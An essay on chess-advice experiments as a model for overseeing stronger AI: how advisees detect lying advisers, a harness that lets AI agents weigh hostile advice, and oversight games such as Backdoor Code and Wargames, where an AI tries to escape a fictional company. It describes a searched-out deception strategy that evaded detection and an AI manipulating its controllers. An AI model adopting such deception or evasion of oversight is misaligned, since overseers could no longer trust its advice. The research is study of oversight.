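An earlier experiment found a similar gap between models' performance in tests and their performance with more natural material. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models in controlled experiments took a source's motives into account much as a rational listener would. According to Robinson and colleagues, the same models did this much less well with advertising from YouTube videos.

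A chess advisee therefore needs more than the ability to recognize a bad move. In Zane's first game, Alex habitually compared the positions that different suggestions would lead to. An AI agent may need someone to build that comparison into its procedure.

### A procedure for deciding when to listen

The remedy does this with what Robinson and colleagues call a vigilance harness, a program that takes the model through a fixed series of steps whenever advice arrives:

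1. The model turns the advice into a specific action, such as clicking a particular link.
2. A separate prompt asks the model to rate that action from −1 to +1.
3. The harness uses the rating to update its belief about whether the adviser is helpful.
4. It compares this belief with the agent's own success rate on that kind of task. If the belief is higher, the agent takes the advised action. Otherwise, it chooses for itself, using a prompt that leaves out the advice.

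Suppose a helpful adviser always leads an agent to success and a hostile one always leads it to failure. If the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its adviser is helpful, it should expect to succeed about 60% of the time by following the advice. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time alone should therefore ignore the advice, even though the adviser is probably helpful. This is the break-even rule for the chess oracle, applied to this case.

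The second step also separates the advice from the argument for it. The rating instructions describe a plan without mentioning an adviser, so the model may judge the plan better partly because the adviser's persuasive reasons are no longer present. Robinson and colleagues' results don't show how much of the benefit comes from removing those reasons and how much from asking for a rating at all.

| Task | No advice | Hostile adviser, with harness | Helpful adviser, with harness |
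|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79.2% | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| Choosing code | 66.7% | 63.3% | 83.3% |
| Shopping | 67.8% | 66.7% | 71.7% |
| Average | 71.2% | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness prevented most of the damage from hostile advice but also most of the benefit from helpful advice. Compared with an agent that ignored every adviser, an agent with the harness scored about four points lower when the adviser was hostile and three points higher when it was helpful. If half of all advisers were hostile, ignoring every adviser would work slightly better on average.

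That average hides the harness's success in the programming task. When between about 17% and 60% of advisers are helpful, using the harness beats both ignoring the adviser and listening without a harness. The agent can therefore gain from advice even when most advisers are hostile, which is what Miller and colleagues hoped for in an advisee.

In web navigation, agents using the harness did worse than agents working alone, whether the adviser was helpful or hostile. The models rated even the helpful adviser's links only +0.05 on average, perhaps because nearly every link on a suspicious site looks dangerous, so they would have rejected a lot of good advice. Rejecting good advice can't be the whole explanation, since an agent that rejected all advice should still have completed about 79% of the tasks. With four tasks, though, chance could account for much of the difference.

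A simpler remedy was to warn the agent that the recommendation might be manipulative and tell it to follow only advice it believed to be correct. The warning raised the average score with a hostile adviser from 30.6% to 48.7%, about half the improvement from the harness, but lowered the score with a helpful adviser from 91.1% to 75.6%. In the programming task, it gave almost no protection.

The warning worked better than the harness against hostile advice in Sokoban. The models rated harmful moves less accurately there than in the other tasks, perhaps because the damage from a bad push often appears only many moves later, as is also true of bad moves in chess.

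The harness also needs an accurate estimate of how often the agent succeeds on its own. When Robinson and colleagues set the threshold at 20% instead of using the agent's measured success rate, agents with hostile advisers completed only 1.4% of the tasks. With the threshold at 50%, they completed 53.1%. An experimenter can measure the right threshold by giving the agent tasks with known answers, but people overseeing an AI system on a problem nobody has solved would have to guess it.

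None of these hostile advisers tried to earn trust first. Their instructions were to steer the agent away from the best choice every time, so each suggestion was evidence against them. If an adviser instead followed Aphyer's plan from the first chess game, a harness that learned from its ratings would trust the adviser most just before the betrayal.

### Chess explanations that sway models

The harness depends on the accuracy of the model's ratings, and language models without an engine judge chess moves poorly. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked several models to explain moves to a club player. Of the 265 moves, 41 were clear mistakes. On its own, GPT-5.4 criticized 39 moves, including only 5 of the clear mistakes. With chess tools, including Stockfish, it criticized 43 moves, including all 41 clear mistakes.

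The models were asked to explain the moves rather than rate them, so asking directly for a rating might have produced better judgements. Still, an advisee that judged chess advice this badly would reject good moves and accept most of the bad ones. Giving the advisee Stockfish would solve this problem, but the advisee would then have little need for an adviser.

An irrelevant explanation can also push a model away from a good move. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, gave the language model Qwen2.5-32B 50 endgame puzzles and measured the probability it assigned to each legal move. The correct move was among the model's three most probable moves in 42% of the puzzles when it saw only the position, and in 26% when it also saw a brief explanation taken from a different puzzle. Explanations in the style of a calculation lowered the figure from 40% to 22%, while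 those in the style of a lesson had a smaller effect.

Parfenova also tried explanations that were written for the right puzzle and named a move. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, and it usually chose the wrong move. These explanations made Qwen much more likely to rank the named move first, but didn't help it find the correct one. Even a fluent remark about another position could make such a model's choices somewhat worse, so a hostile adviser wouldn't need a clever lie. However, the test scored Qwen's immediate preferences without letting it work through the position first, and Qwen2.5-32B is much weaker than the agents that Robinson and colleagues tested.

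Asking another AI model to grade explanations may not protect the advisee. Hebbar and colleagues tested an existing AI judge that uses an expert's commentary and engine analysis to score chess commentary for relevance and completeness. In one example, it gave an average of 4.9 out of 5 to a commentary in which two of the three main claims were false.

They then collected 451 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable statements were wrong. The judge gave 33.5% of these a relevance score of at least 4 out of 5. Among commentaries written by GPT-5.4 without tools, 96.9% of the mostly false ones scored that high, as did 96.9% of the full set. A false commentary can still be about the right subject, so a high relevance score isn't always a mistake. But an advisee choosing between explanations could use these scores to learn which adviser wrote well, while learning almost nothing about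 which explanation was true.

Hebbar and colleagues got better results by splitting each commentary into small claims and giving the judge tools to check them. For example, if a commentary says that a queen on e4 attacks a bishop on b4, a program can list every square the queen attacks. Of 29 claims that four chess players all confidently marked as wrong, GPT-5.4 missed 48% without tools and 21% with them. In a larger sample, the players usually agreed when the judge with tools rejected a claim, but often disagreed when it approved one. An advisee could therefore use such a judge to reject bad explanations, but shouldn't treat its approval as proof that an explanation is sound.

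One-sided explanations affect people too. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high school graduates an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to check. Half the answers were wrong. Adding an explanation that argued for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, and of wrong answers from about 53% to 58%. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, people accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones. Only 25 people saw each version, and those who saw both sides still judged only 60% of the answers correctly.

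## How much skill the advisee must bring

A chess rating measures how well a player finds moves and plays them out. An advisee also has to judge both the moves that advisers propose and the advisers themselves. Players have no rating for either skill, although the advice games depend heavily on both.

Ciancarini and Pareschi's coding scheme for chess research makes similar distinctions, with separate categories for calculating future moves, comparing alternatives, selecting a move and assessing one's own confidence.

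An advisee can do well at the task and still be bad at spotting dishonest advice, or the reverse. Alex won his game while trusting a liar, and Max lost his but identified both liars afterwards. Among the AI agents that Robinson and colleagues tested, those that worked well alone were not clearly harder to mislead.

An experimenter could test each skill separately. Showing the player a position without advice would test how well the player finds moves. Adding two suggestions, without the advisers' names or arguments, would test how well the player judges moves. To test how well the player judges advisers, the experimenter could hide the board and show only what the advisers said and how their earlier suggestions turned out. A full game tests all three skills at once, so we can't tell from a loss which one was missing.

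Being good at chess may even make an advisee worse at using advisers. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), expertise in a field lowers people's trust in AI advice and makes them less likely to follow it, while people over-rely on AI when they accept poor advice because they lack the judgement to see that it is wrong. In the paper, "experts" are people who consider themselves experts, whatever their credentials, so a player who overrates their own chess might turn down good advice. Something like this may have happened in *AI debate*, where the strongest reader, rated 2100, dismissed the honest adviser's objections as nonsense.

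Unlike chess players, who find out how their games ended, physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, so it is hard for them to tell whose advice they should have taken.

### Is judging easier than finding?

Much of the hope for overseeing stronger AI rests on the belief that judging work is easier than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a large program written by a language model. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in it, but if another model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily check whether it is real.

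In that example, the person checks a claim that something is wrong, which is much easier than checking a claim that nothing is wrong. People arguing about the principle on LessWrong noted that a security hole is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, but that confirming a program has none is hard.

The same is true of chess. One reply is enough to show that a move loses the queen, but a move is safe only if every reply is harmless. An honest adviser who sees the flaw in a bad move and can show it is therefore very useful to the advisee. If the honest adviser misses the flaw, as Zane did with 17. d6, the advisee has to find it alone.

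The judge's instructions in the debate experiment by Elasky and colleagues rely on this difference. To reject a program, the judge needed a specific input that produced a wrong output, and had to trace the program's steps itself. A general argument that the code looked fragile was not enough. A chess advisee could likewise adopt a rule of rejecting a move only after seeing a line of play that ends in an obvious loss. That rule would have saved Max's queen. But it would also let through any bad move whose consequences come too late for the advisee to follow, including most moves that are bad for long-term reasons.

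Finding an answer is sometimes easier than checking one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that producing an answer gets easier as the number of right answers grows, because one is enough, whereas a checker may have to rule on borderline cases. One person in the LessWrong discussion gave the example of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can do it by making the pile twelve inches tall, but judging a pile that is barely over six inches takes precise instruments. A chess player in a comfortable position may similarly have five adequate moves, find one at once, and still not know whether an adviser's strange-looking alternative is sound.

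The same person's answer was to send the borderline pile back and ask for a taller one. Likewise, an advisee can refuse a move they don't understand and ask for a simpler one, though this weakens their play somewhat. Another participant replied that an adversary will look for cases that fool the judge. In chess, a liar will avoid moves that confuse the advisee and choose ones the advisee wrongly believes they understand, so the advisee won't think to send them back.

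The number of options matters too. The same paper shows that choosing among several answers is strictly easier than checking a single answer if one of the options is right, because the chooser can work by elimination. Zane's advisees almost had this guarantee, because one of their three advisers was always honest, but honest advisers make mistakes. With a single adviser, as in the basic 2020 oracle design, the advisee can't work by elimination and has to check the one move it is given.

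In *Hard2Verify* (2025), AI models wrote solutions to hard math problems and then checked their own work step by step. The models consistently checked a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The paper presents this as a reason for optimism that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

But these two numbers aren't directly comparable. Suppose 70 of a model's 100 steps are right. A checker that approves every step will also be right on 70 of them, matching the first number without any judgement. The result shows that the models did better than blanket approval. It is less informative about whether a weak checker could catch a strong model's mistakes, and none of the models was trying to deceive anybody.

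In the chess cases, judging a move was easier than finding one when its consequences appeared within the few moves the advisee could calculate. Alex said he could compare positions he would never have thought of reaching. The player rated 1450 who questioned Willis's advisers did not have this advantage, because the refutation of h4 was too many moves deep for the player to calculate.

### How few moves decide a game

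Some moves in a chess game matter more than others. If they all mattered equally, an advisee with slightly better than average judgement would slowly come out ahead. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured how much a cheating player gains from a handful of engine moves.

Both players were copies of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500. A third copy, at its full strength of 3190, watched the game and could replace White's move a limited number of times. Each average comes from a million games. The last column uses the Elo formula to convert the score into the rating points White would have had to gain to do equally well without help:

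| Help for White | Average score | Equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | 0 |
| One engine move at a random point | 0.512 | None |
| Five engine moves at random points | 0.585 | About 50 points |
| One well-timed engine move | 0.705 | About 140 points |
| Two well-timed engine moves | 0.822 | About 255 points |

One strong move at the right moment helped far more than five at random moments. In most positions, a 1500-rated player's own move is good enough, or the player soon wastes the advantage that the strong move gives.

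Keren tried two ways of timing the help. In the simpler one, the helper estimated White's expected score after the helper's move and after the moves White would probably play alone, and stepped in when the difference exceeded a threshold. White scored 0.656 with one intervention (at a threshold of 0.205), 0.838 with three and 0.907 with four. In the second, the helper also considered whether a bigger opportunity was likely to come later, and stepped in only if acting now looked at least as good as waiting. This raised the score with one intervention to 0.705.

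The helper could choose when to intervene because it knew both the strong move and the move White was about to play instead. An advisee who hears suggestions on every turn knows neither, and has to notice which of their own intended moves is the mistake. The random interventions show that they would gain little by listening at arbitrary moments.

People would probably gain less than these engines did. Keren compared the engine games with games between people rated 1500 to 1520 on Lichess. When White reached a position at move 30 with an expected score of 0.75, the engines went on to average 0.81 and the people 0.64. Keren therefore estimates that one well-timed move would raise a human player's score to about 0.63. Even an advisee who judges advice perfectly needs some skill at finding moves to benefit from it.

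A few bad moves could probably do similar harm, although Keren didn't test this. A single blunder can turn a won game into a lost one. A hostile adviser may also find more opportunities than a helper. The helper has to wait until the player is about to make a mistake, and when Keren allowed three interventions, only 44% of games used all three, often because White was already winning. A hostile adviser can act in any position where a bad move looks good. But the advisee can refuse a bad suggestion, and a 1500 opponent may fail to punish it.

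Suppose an advisee picks the sound move in 80% of critical choices, and one wrong choice loses the game. The chance of getting through three such choices is 0.8^3, or 0.51. For ten choices it is 0.8^10, or 0.11. To get through ten choices half the time, the advisee would have to be right about 93% of the time. Like the estimates based on debate judges' accuracy, these figures are too pessimistic for games between weak players, who can sometimes recover from a mistake.

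### Who can tell a good move from a bad one?

The chess training app that shows players two moves and asks which is better seems to offer data on exactly this question. Its developer published the median difference in winning chances between the two moves for several rating bands:

| App rating | Median difference |
|---|---|
| 0–400 | 44.1 percentage points |
| 1200–1600 | 31.5 |
| 2000–2400 | 18.5 |
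| 2400–2800 | 6.5 |
| 2800–3200 | 8.1 |

These figures describe the puzzles that the app assigns to each rating band, not how well anyone solved them, so they aren't evidence that a 1400 player can tell two moves apart when they differ by about 32 points. The developer also says that the matching of puzzles to players still needs more calibration. The app derives its ratings from the strength of the people who originally played the moves, and the developer warns that a user's number is very unlikely to match their real chess rating.

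So the table reflects a sensible assumption, that weaker players need a larger difference. The app stores its users' answers, which could eventually show whether this is right. One user objected that players in real games often never consider the correct move, and that anyone who has narrowed a position down to two moves has already done much of the work. This is a fair criticism of a training tool, but starting with two moves is closer to an advantage in an advice experiment, where advisers narrow down the options and the advisee chooses between them.

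Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, approached the question with a formula instead of human subjects. It gives the probability that a player picks the better of the two best moves in a position:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

Here Δ is the difference between the two moves' engine evaluations, and Δ₀ is how small a difference the player can see. When Δ equals Δ₀, p is about 0.73. Barthelemy set Δ₀ at one pawn for beginners, half a pawn for intermediate players and a tenth of a pawn for experts.

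An engine's recommendation comes with a whole line of best moves for both sides, and a player who wants to understand it has to get all of them right. Take a line of eight moves, four by each side, in which the best move is always half a pawn better than the next:

| Player | Chance on each move | Chance on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 62% | 2% |
| Intermediate | 73% | 8% |
| Expert | 99% | 95% |

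Barthelemy expresses the difficulty of a line in bits, where each additional bit halves the chance of getting the whole line right. The line in this example is about 5.5 bits for the beginner, 3.6 for the intermediate player and 0.1 for the expert. Four bits is equivalent to picking one of 16 equally likely outcomes, and Barthelemy treats anything above that as more than people can comfortably handle.

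In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, lines averaged between six and seven bits for beginners at every stage of the game. For experts, they were often below four bits, especially in the middle of the game. Barthelemy concludes that the lines engines recommend are often too complex for most non-experts, and wants engines to show how hard a line is to play as well as how good it is.

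But no beginner took part in this study, and the positions came from games between some of the best players in the world. The formula also assumes that big differences are easy to see. When two moves differ in value by four pawns, it gives a beginner a 98% chance of choosing correctly. Willis's h3 and h4 differed by that much, and the player rated 1450 still chose the wrong one.

One failure doesn't refute a probability, but the reason for it matters. The formula doesn't account for how deep in the line the difference lies, and a dishonest adviser looks for moves with a large difference that is well hidden. Barthelemy's results are therefore a better guide to how well players can follow an honest adviser's analysis than to how well they can resist a dishonest adviser.

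### A baseline test with no liars

Before testing deception, it would help to know how well people choose between two honest advisers. The LessWrong commenter who divided chess ratings into about ten levels proposed an experiment on this that one person could run with a few chess engines.

The player first finds an engine of about their own strength, uses it as an adviser in games against other engines, and records the rating the pair achieves. They repeat this with a series of advisers, each about one level stronger than the last. Then they play with two advisers of different strengths at once, without knowing which is stronger. In one version, the player sees only each engine's top moves and their scores. In another, they can also see the lines behind those moves. In a third, they can use the engines however they like, including making them play each other.

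The commenter expected the player's rating with two advisers to fall between the ratings with each adviser alone. A player who can tell which adviser is better will be near the higher rating. One who guesses will be halfway between the two if every move matters equally, but near the lower rating if a few blunders decide the game. For example, if the weaker adviser suggests four losing moves that the stronger one would avoid, a player who flips a coin each time will avoid all four in only one game out of 16.

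Stronger advisers may be harder to tell apart, even when the gap between them is larger. A 2700 engine and a 3300 engine are further apart than an 1800 and a 2100, but both are far above the player, who may reach a point where every choice is a guess. The commenter also wondered whether players would side with the worse adviser because it is closer to their own level and so agrees with them more often.

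Testing whether players can distinguish two honest engines would make failures in the deception games easier to interpret. If a 1200-rated player can't do this at a certain level, their failure to spot a liar at that level may have nothing to do with lying. An experimenter could also replace the human with a script that uses a weak engine to choose between suggestions, and play thousands of games.

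The commenter thought the experiment would be hard to run well because weak engines make mistakes that people wouldn't make, strong players draw more often, and ratings far above human level are hard to calibrate. The commenter also had little wish to run it, doubting that any result from a chess analogy would change people's minds about the larger questions. That may be true of people's views on AI risk in general, but it is a weaker objection if the aim is only to find out what the chess games measure.

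### Success rates when the gap grows

Engels and colleagues used four games between AI models to estimate how well oversight works as the gap in ability widens. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy among them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company. The fourth game is debate before a weaker judge.

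At a gap of 400 Elo points between overseer and overseen, they estimate these success rates for the overseer:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate barely helped the judge. Its success rate is much higher than those of the other games, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games. The rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

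The 400-point gap is in Chatbot Arena ratings, not chess ratings. On Chatbot Arena, people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one, and Engels and colleagues use the ratings as a rough measure of general ability. Two of the rates are close to the 9% that the chess formula gives for the same gap, only by coincidence. Engels and colleagues projected the rates from fitted curves, letting a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, whenever that improves the odds. The strongest model in the games was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. For these reasons, the percentages are less useful than the comparison between games. The same gap can leave an overseer with very different chances depending on the task, so we couldn't infer the success rate for code review from the rate for chess.

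### Measuring how much honest advice survives

A raw score in an advice game depends on the opponent, the advisers and the advisee's own chess. To isolate the effect of the liars, an experimenter can compare three scores against the same opponent: the advisee's unaided score, their score when all the advisers are honest, and their score with a mixture of honest and hostile advisers. The share of honest advice recovered is

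(score with mixed advisers − unaided score)/(score with honest advisers − unaided score)

A share of 1 means that the liars did no damage, 0 means that the advisee did no better than when playing alone, and a negative share means that the advisee would have done better to ignore all the advice. Suppose an advisee scores 0.20 unaided and 0.80 with honest advisers. If they score 0.35 with mixed advisers, the share is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, so they kept a quarter of the gain from honest advice. If they score 0.10, the share is −0.10/0.60, or about −0.17.

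A positive share doesn't prove good judgement. If one adviser in three is honest, an advisee who picks an adviser at random and obeys them all game will score about 0.80/3, or 0.27, assuming the liars always make the advisee lose. That score already gives a share of 0.11. The advisee who scored 0.35 did better, so they must have judged something correctly.

The comparison with obeying a random adviser matters even more when the advisee is weak. In Zane's first game, obeying a random adviser would have raised Alex's expected score from about 0.09 to 0.28, about 25% of the gain from honest advice. An experimenter should report that percentage next to the advisee's own.

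The formula also applies outside chess. If half the advisers in the tests by Robinson and colleagues had been hostile, the agents would have completed about 61% of the tasks on average, compared with 71% alone and 91% with helpful advice, so the recovered share is about −0.5. For the programming task alone, the share is about 0.1. The procedure for rating advice raises it to about 0.2, which means the agents would still have lost most of the benefit of helpful advice.

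### Advisees who are too weak or too strong

Engels and colleagues assume that skill at any game has a floor and a ceiling. Below some level of general ability, everyone plays equally badly, as toddlers do at chess. Above another level, more ability stops helping, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. They saw this pattern in a simple counting game, where more capable models played better until they discovered the winning strategy and then stopped improving. An advice experiment can go wrong if the advisee's ability is too close to either the floor or the ceiling.

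A complete beginner who loses every game alone and can't judge any advice might obey one of three advisers at random. If only one adviser is honest, the recovered share will be one third, however skilled the liars are and however well the honest adviser argues. The experiment would then measure only the proportion of honest advisers, which the experimenter already knew. A beginner may also misread the moves so often that even honest advisers can't help much, leaving little value to recover.

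An advisee at the other end hardly needs advice. Suppose they score 0.75 alone and 0.80 with honest advisers. The liars will probably fail, but only because the advisee can see the good moves without help. The measurement also becomes very noisy. Over 100 games without draws, chance alone gives the mixed score a standard error of about 0.04. Because honest advice adds only 0.05 to this advisee's score, the error in the recovered share is about 0.8, so a true share of 0.5 could easily come out above 1 or below 0. For the advisee who goes from 0.20 to 0.80 with honest advice, the error is only about 0.08. The stronger advisee would have to play roughly a hundred times as many games for the same precision.

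Zane's rule that the opponent should beat the advisee nearly every time pushes the advisee's unaided score toward zero, so bad advice can hardly lower it. Miller and colleagues suggested an opponent equal to the advisee, which makes harm easier to detect as well as benefit, provided that the advisers are much stronger than both players.

One LessWrong reader suggested checking the gaps in skill with control games before adding any deception. The advisee and the advisers would each play the opponent alone, with the advisers writing explanations for their moves as in the real experiment. The reader expected small differences in thinking time to matter little, since extra time might add 100 rating points but nowhere near 500. These games would measure the advisee's unaided score and confirm that the advisers can still beat the opponent while explaining their moves. Measuring the advisee's score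 with honest advisers would take a separate set of games, because an advisee may misunderstand or reject good advice even when nobody is lying.

With those scores, an experimenter could keep the same advisers and vary the advisee's rating, choosing opponents to match. Advisees with low ratings would presumably do no better than blind obedience. The rating at which advisees began to beat it consistently would directly measure the skill an advisee needs, at least against those liars.

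## What chess-advice games can and cannot test

Nobody has yet played enough chess-advice games to measure how much skill an advisee needs. The chess cases also differ in almost every feature that could affect the answer. The table compares the design by Miller and colleagues, Zane's two games, Willis's positions in *AI debate*, and the games that Le Mercier and colleagues ran with four copies of a language model.

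| | 2020 design | Zane's games | Willis's positions | Four-model games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers | One chess program | Three people | Two fictional AIs, both written by Willis | Four models that advise one another and vote |
| Liars | One or none, by random draw | Two | One | One or none |
| What the advisee knows | The odds, but not the outcome | That two are lying | In the second position, that at least one is lying | Nothing, or that one may be lying |
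| Argument | Reasons allowed; in one variant, two oracles argue | Free discussion | A fixed exchange, or answers to readers' questions | One round of analysis, one of recommendations |
| Opponent | As strong as the advisee | Stronger than the advisee | None | Stockfish, weakened to 2200 |
| Measure of success | Game results, and the odds at which the advisee stops listening | The game result, and a guess about who lied | Whether the reader chose the better move | The engine evaluation of the final position |
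| Sample | None yet | 2 games | 2 positions, fewer than 10 choices | 14 conditions of 20 games |

Two games can show that something is possible, such as an advisee winning while trusting a liar, but not how often it happens. The four-model games are much more numerous but have no separate advisee. On each turn, Stockfish supplies four moves of varying quality. Each model, including the liar, analyzes one of them, reads the other analyses, recommends a move and votes. These games are therefore good evidence about a liar among equals, but not about a weak player with strong advisers.

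### Questions the games can answer

Advice games can show whether advice of unknown honesty is better than none, but only if the advisee also plays without advice. Zane's advisees never did, but Le Mercier and colleagues included this comparison. In a typical game, one model choosing alone did better than a group of four that included a liar. The lone model finished level with the opponent, while the group finished about one pawn behind, or nearly three behind if the liar used more refined strategies. A group of four honest models finished about two pawns ahead.

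They also replaced the liar with an honest but weak player, and the group still finished about a pawn ahead, so most of the damage came from the lying rather than from bad chess.

Experimenters can also test which rules of communication help, by changing one rule and keeping everything else the same. A warning that one of the four models might be lying cost the group about 1.5 pawns when nobody was lying. Honest models accused one another and sometimes themselves. With the more refined liar present, the same warning improved the result by about 4.3 pawns. If we treat these typical results as averages, the warning is worth giving when a liar is present in more than

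1.5/(1.5 + 4.3)

or about 26% of games. Against the less refined liar, the threshold is about 45%. Both figures are rough, because each condition had only 20 games.

Le Mercier and colleagues also trained a small separate model to spot liars. It helped most when they silently removed the suspect from the group. But when they showed the group that it had cleared everybody, honest models that had rightly disagreed with the majority gave in more than twice as often. A human advisee who hears that the advisers are probably honest might likewise stop checking the moves they suggest.

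Chess also makes it easy to vary the skill gap. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a list of chess engines in April 2026. An experimenter can weaken an engine in steps, so the same advisee could face advisers ranging from slightly stronger than the advisee to far stronger than any human.

### How chess differs from real oversight

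A chess player knows exactly what counts as success, whereas medical researchers might disagree about whether a treatment has worked if it adds three months of life but causes constant pain. Chess is still useful as an easy case. If lying advisers regularly cause players to lose even when the players have a clear goal and see the result of every game, we should not expect people to do better when the goal is in dispute. Success in chess would be weaker evidence about how people would do in those harder cases. Miller and colleagues expect to learn more from games that differ from chess by having more than two players, luck or hidden information.

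Zane's advisees always had one honest adviser. People who consult three AI systems have no such guarantee, since systems with similar training could share hidden aims. An advice game doesn't need this guarantee, and the 2020 design doesn't include it. One LessWrong reader proposed a version in which a single adviser has a secret goal. The advisee would play about ten games in a row against an equally strong opponent and should win five without help. Debate is harder to adapt because it relies on an honest debater to expose the lie.

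Zane's advisees were also supposed to know the number of liars. Experimenters could remove this knowledge by drawing a number from zero to three at random before each game, then telling some advisees the odds and others nothing. The four-model games suggest that this would matter, because the models that received a warning behaved as if a liar were certainly present.

Human liars may be much worse at deception than a capable AI. But Aphyer, who lied to Alex in Zane's first game, suggested that people may be specialized for social deception, so AI might surpass them at it later than at most other skills. Human liars would then be a fair substitute for AI for some time. However, an AI doesn't need a natural talent for lying if somebody can improve its lies by trial and error. Le Mercier and colleagues used a computer search to vary features such as the liar's persona and its way of attacking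 the leading move. The search favored combinations that did more damage and escaped detection. The later liars did about one and a half times as much damage as the early ones. An advisee's success against human liars is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how well the same advisee would do against an AI.

Ordinary engines also don't set traps for the advisee, as a reader of Zane's second report pointed out. Komodo looks for good moves, not for moves that a beginner will answer badly, so the liars had to talk Max into a mistake. Against an opponent that sets traps, a liar could do harm just by not mentioning one, which would be hard to distinguish from an honest oversight such as Zane's failure to see 17... b6.

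The reader suggested playing against a human or against a program trained to beat humans, such as an easier version of the Leela that starts without its queen. Programs that imitate people are another option. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026) reports, based on the developer's own measurements, that the program Chessbook-1 matches a chosen Lichess rating better than two similar programs, Maia-3 and Allie 2.0, and makes the kind of mistakes people make when short of time.

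Whether an experiment should include traps depends on what the opponent represents. An ordinary engine is a reasonable model of a disease such as cancer, but an opponent that sets traps would be a better model of a rival company or army.

Finally, a chess advisee can judge earlier advice by its results, which an overseer may be unable to do. Zane banned test games partly to keep such evidence out, but the moves already played still provide some. Single positions avoid this problem. The four-model games also avoided it, because the models saw only the current position and, in most conditions, a different model could be the liar on each turn.

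Hindsight may not be so unrealistic, though. The LessWrong reader who preferred single positions thought that judging which advice had worked out would be very valuable in real AI research, and that the main open question was whether debate adds anything to that. Experimenters could test this by letting only some advisees see how earlier advice turned out, then comparing how much debate helps each group.

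### Warnings in the 2020 proposal

Miller and colleagues also warned that practice with chess oracles would be no use against an AI that could "hack its human controllers' brains" and make them act against their own interests. A chess player who distrusts an oracle can ignore its message and lose only the benefit of the advice. That defense fails if reading the message is enough for the AI to manipulate the player.

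Miller and colleagues also warn that AI developers who outsmart a chess oracle might become too confident that they could safely handle a far more powerful one. They therefore want experiments with many kinds of games and different settings for each. Results that held across all of these would be more likely to apply to powerful oracles. If the results varied, researchers could work out when people can handle an untrustworthy oracle, and use powerful ones only under those conditions.

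Finally, Miller and colleagues warn that a hostile oracle's designs could themselves be dangerous. Somebody could use a flawed design from the bridge task to fool real engineers, or an engineer could build it by mistake if the plans were mislabeled. A task to design helpful organisms would be much more dangerous, because the oracle might design a deadly virus that looked beneficial. They suggest that researchers might sometimes have to erase a hostile oracle's strategies before anybody sees them.

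Knowing how to train a hostile oracle could be dangerous too. Miller and colleagues compare this to research that makes viruses more dangerous to understand them better. They reply that if people are going to build such oracles anyway, the experiments would at least provide practice in detecting and resisting them.

Le Mercier and colleagues released 240 strategies for deceiving a group of models, along with the code that produced them. They argue that the strategies are specific to chess and that anyone attacking another field would have to rewrite the instructions and repeat the search. That is a good argument that the strategies are safe to release, but a weaker one for the search method, which they expect to work on other tasks.

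### A stronger study

A better experiment would have the same advisees play the same opponents alone, with three honest advisers, and with a mixture of honest and hostile advisers. These three conditions are needed to calculate the share of honest advice recovered. A fourth condition, with weak but honest advisers in place of the hostile ones, would separate the effect of lying from that of bad advice. Researchers would have to repeat all four conditions at several skill gaps.

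Ciancarini and Pareschi caution that an improvement in people's performance with AI help doesn't show that the combination is better than either partner alone. An advisee with three honest superhuman advisers can win nearly every game by obeying them, so that condition measures the value of the advice rather than how well the advisee judges it.

To work out how many games each condition needs, suppose the advisee wins 50% of games alone and 65% with mixed advice. By the Elo formula, 65% is the score we would expect of a player about 108 points stronger than the opponent. For win rates p₁ and p₂, the number of games per condition is approximately

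n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With these win rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275)/0.0225 ≈ 166

A slightly more exact formula gives about 170 games per condition. Distinguishing 50% from 55% would take about 1,560, and 50% from 80% fewer than 40.

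Small experiments can easily miss an effect of this size. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had language models play 30 games against each level of an engine, which was enough for a rough rating. But an advice experiment with 30 games per condition would detect the difference between 50% and 65% only about 22% of the time.

Luck also increases the number of games needed to detect a difference in skill. According to figures quoted by a LessWrong reader, a player one standard deviation better than the opponent wins about 73% of the time in chess but only 54% in backgammon. By the same formula, distinguishing that advantage from an even score takes about 70 games of chess and 3,000 of backgammon.

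The formula assumes that the games are independent, but games played by the same person are not. If one advisee played all 170 games, the result would apply mainly to that advisee, who would also improve with practice. The study needs many advisees, who should play the conditions in different orders.

Le Mercier and colleagues started each condition from the same set of openings, which makes the comparison more precise. They also used the engine's evaluation of the final position, which carries more information than a win or a loss. But a beginner can lose from a position that an engine scores at +2, so a study with human advisees should report both the evaluation and the game's result.

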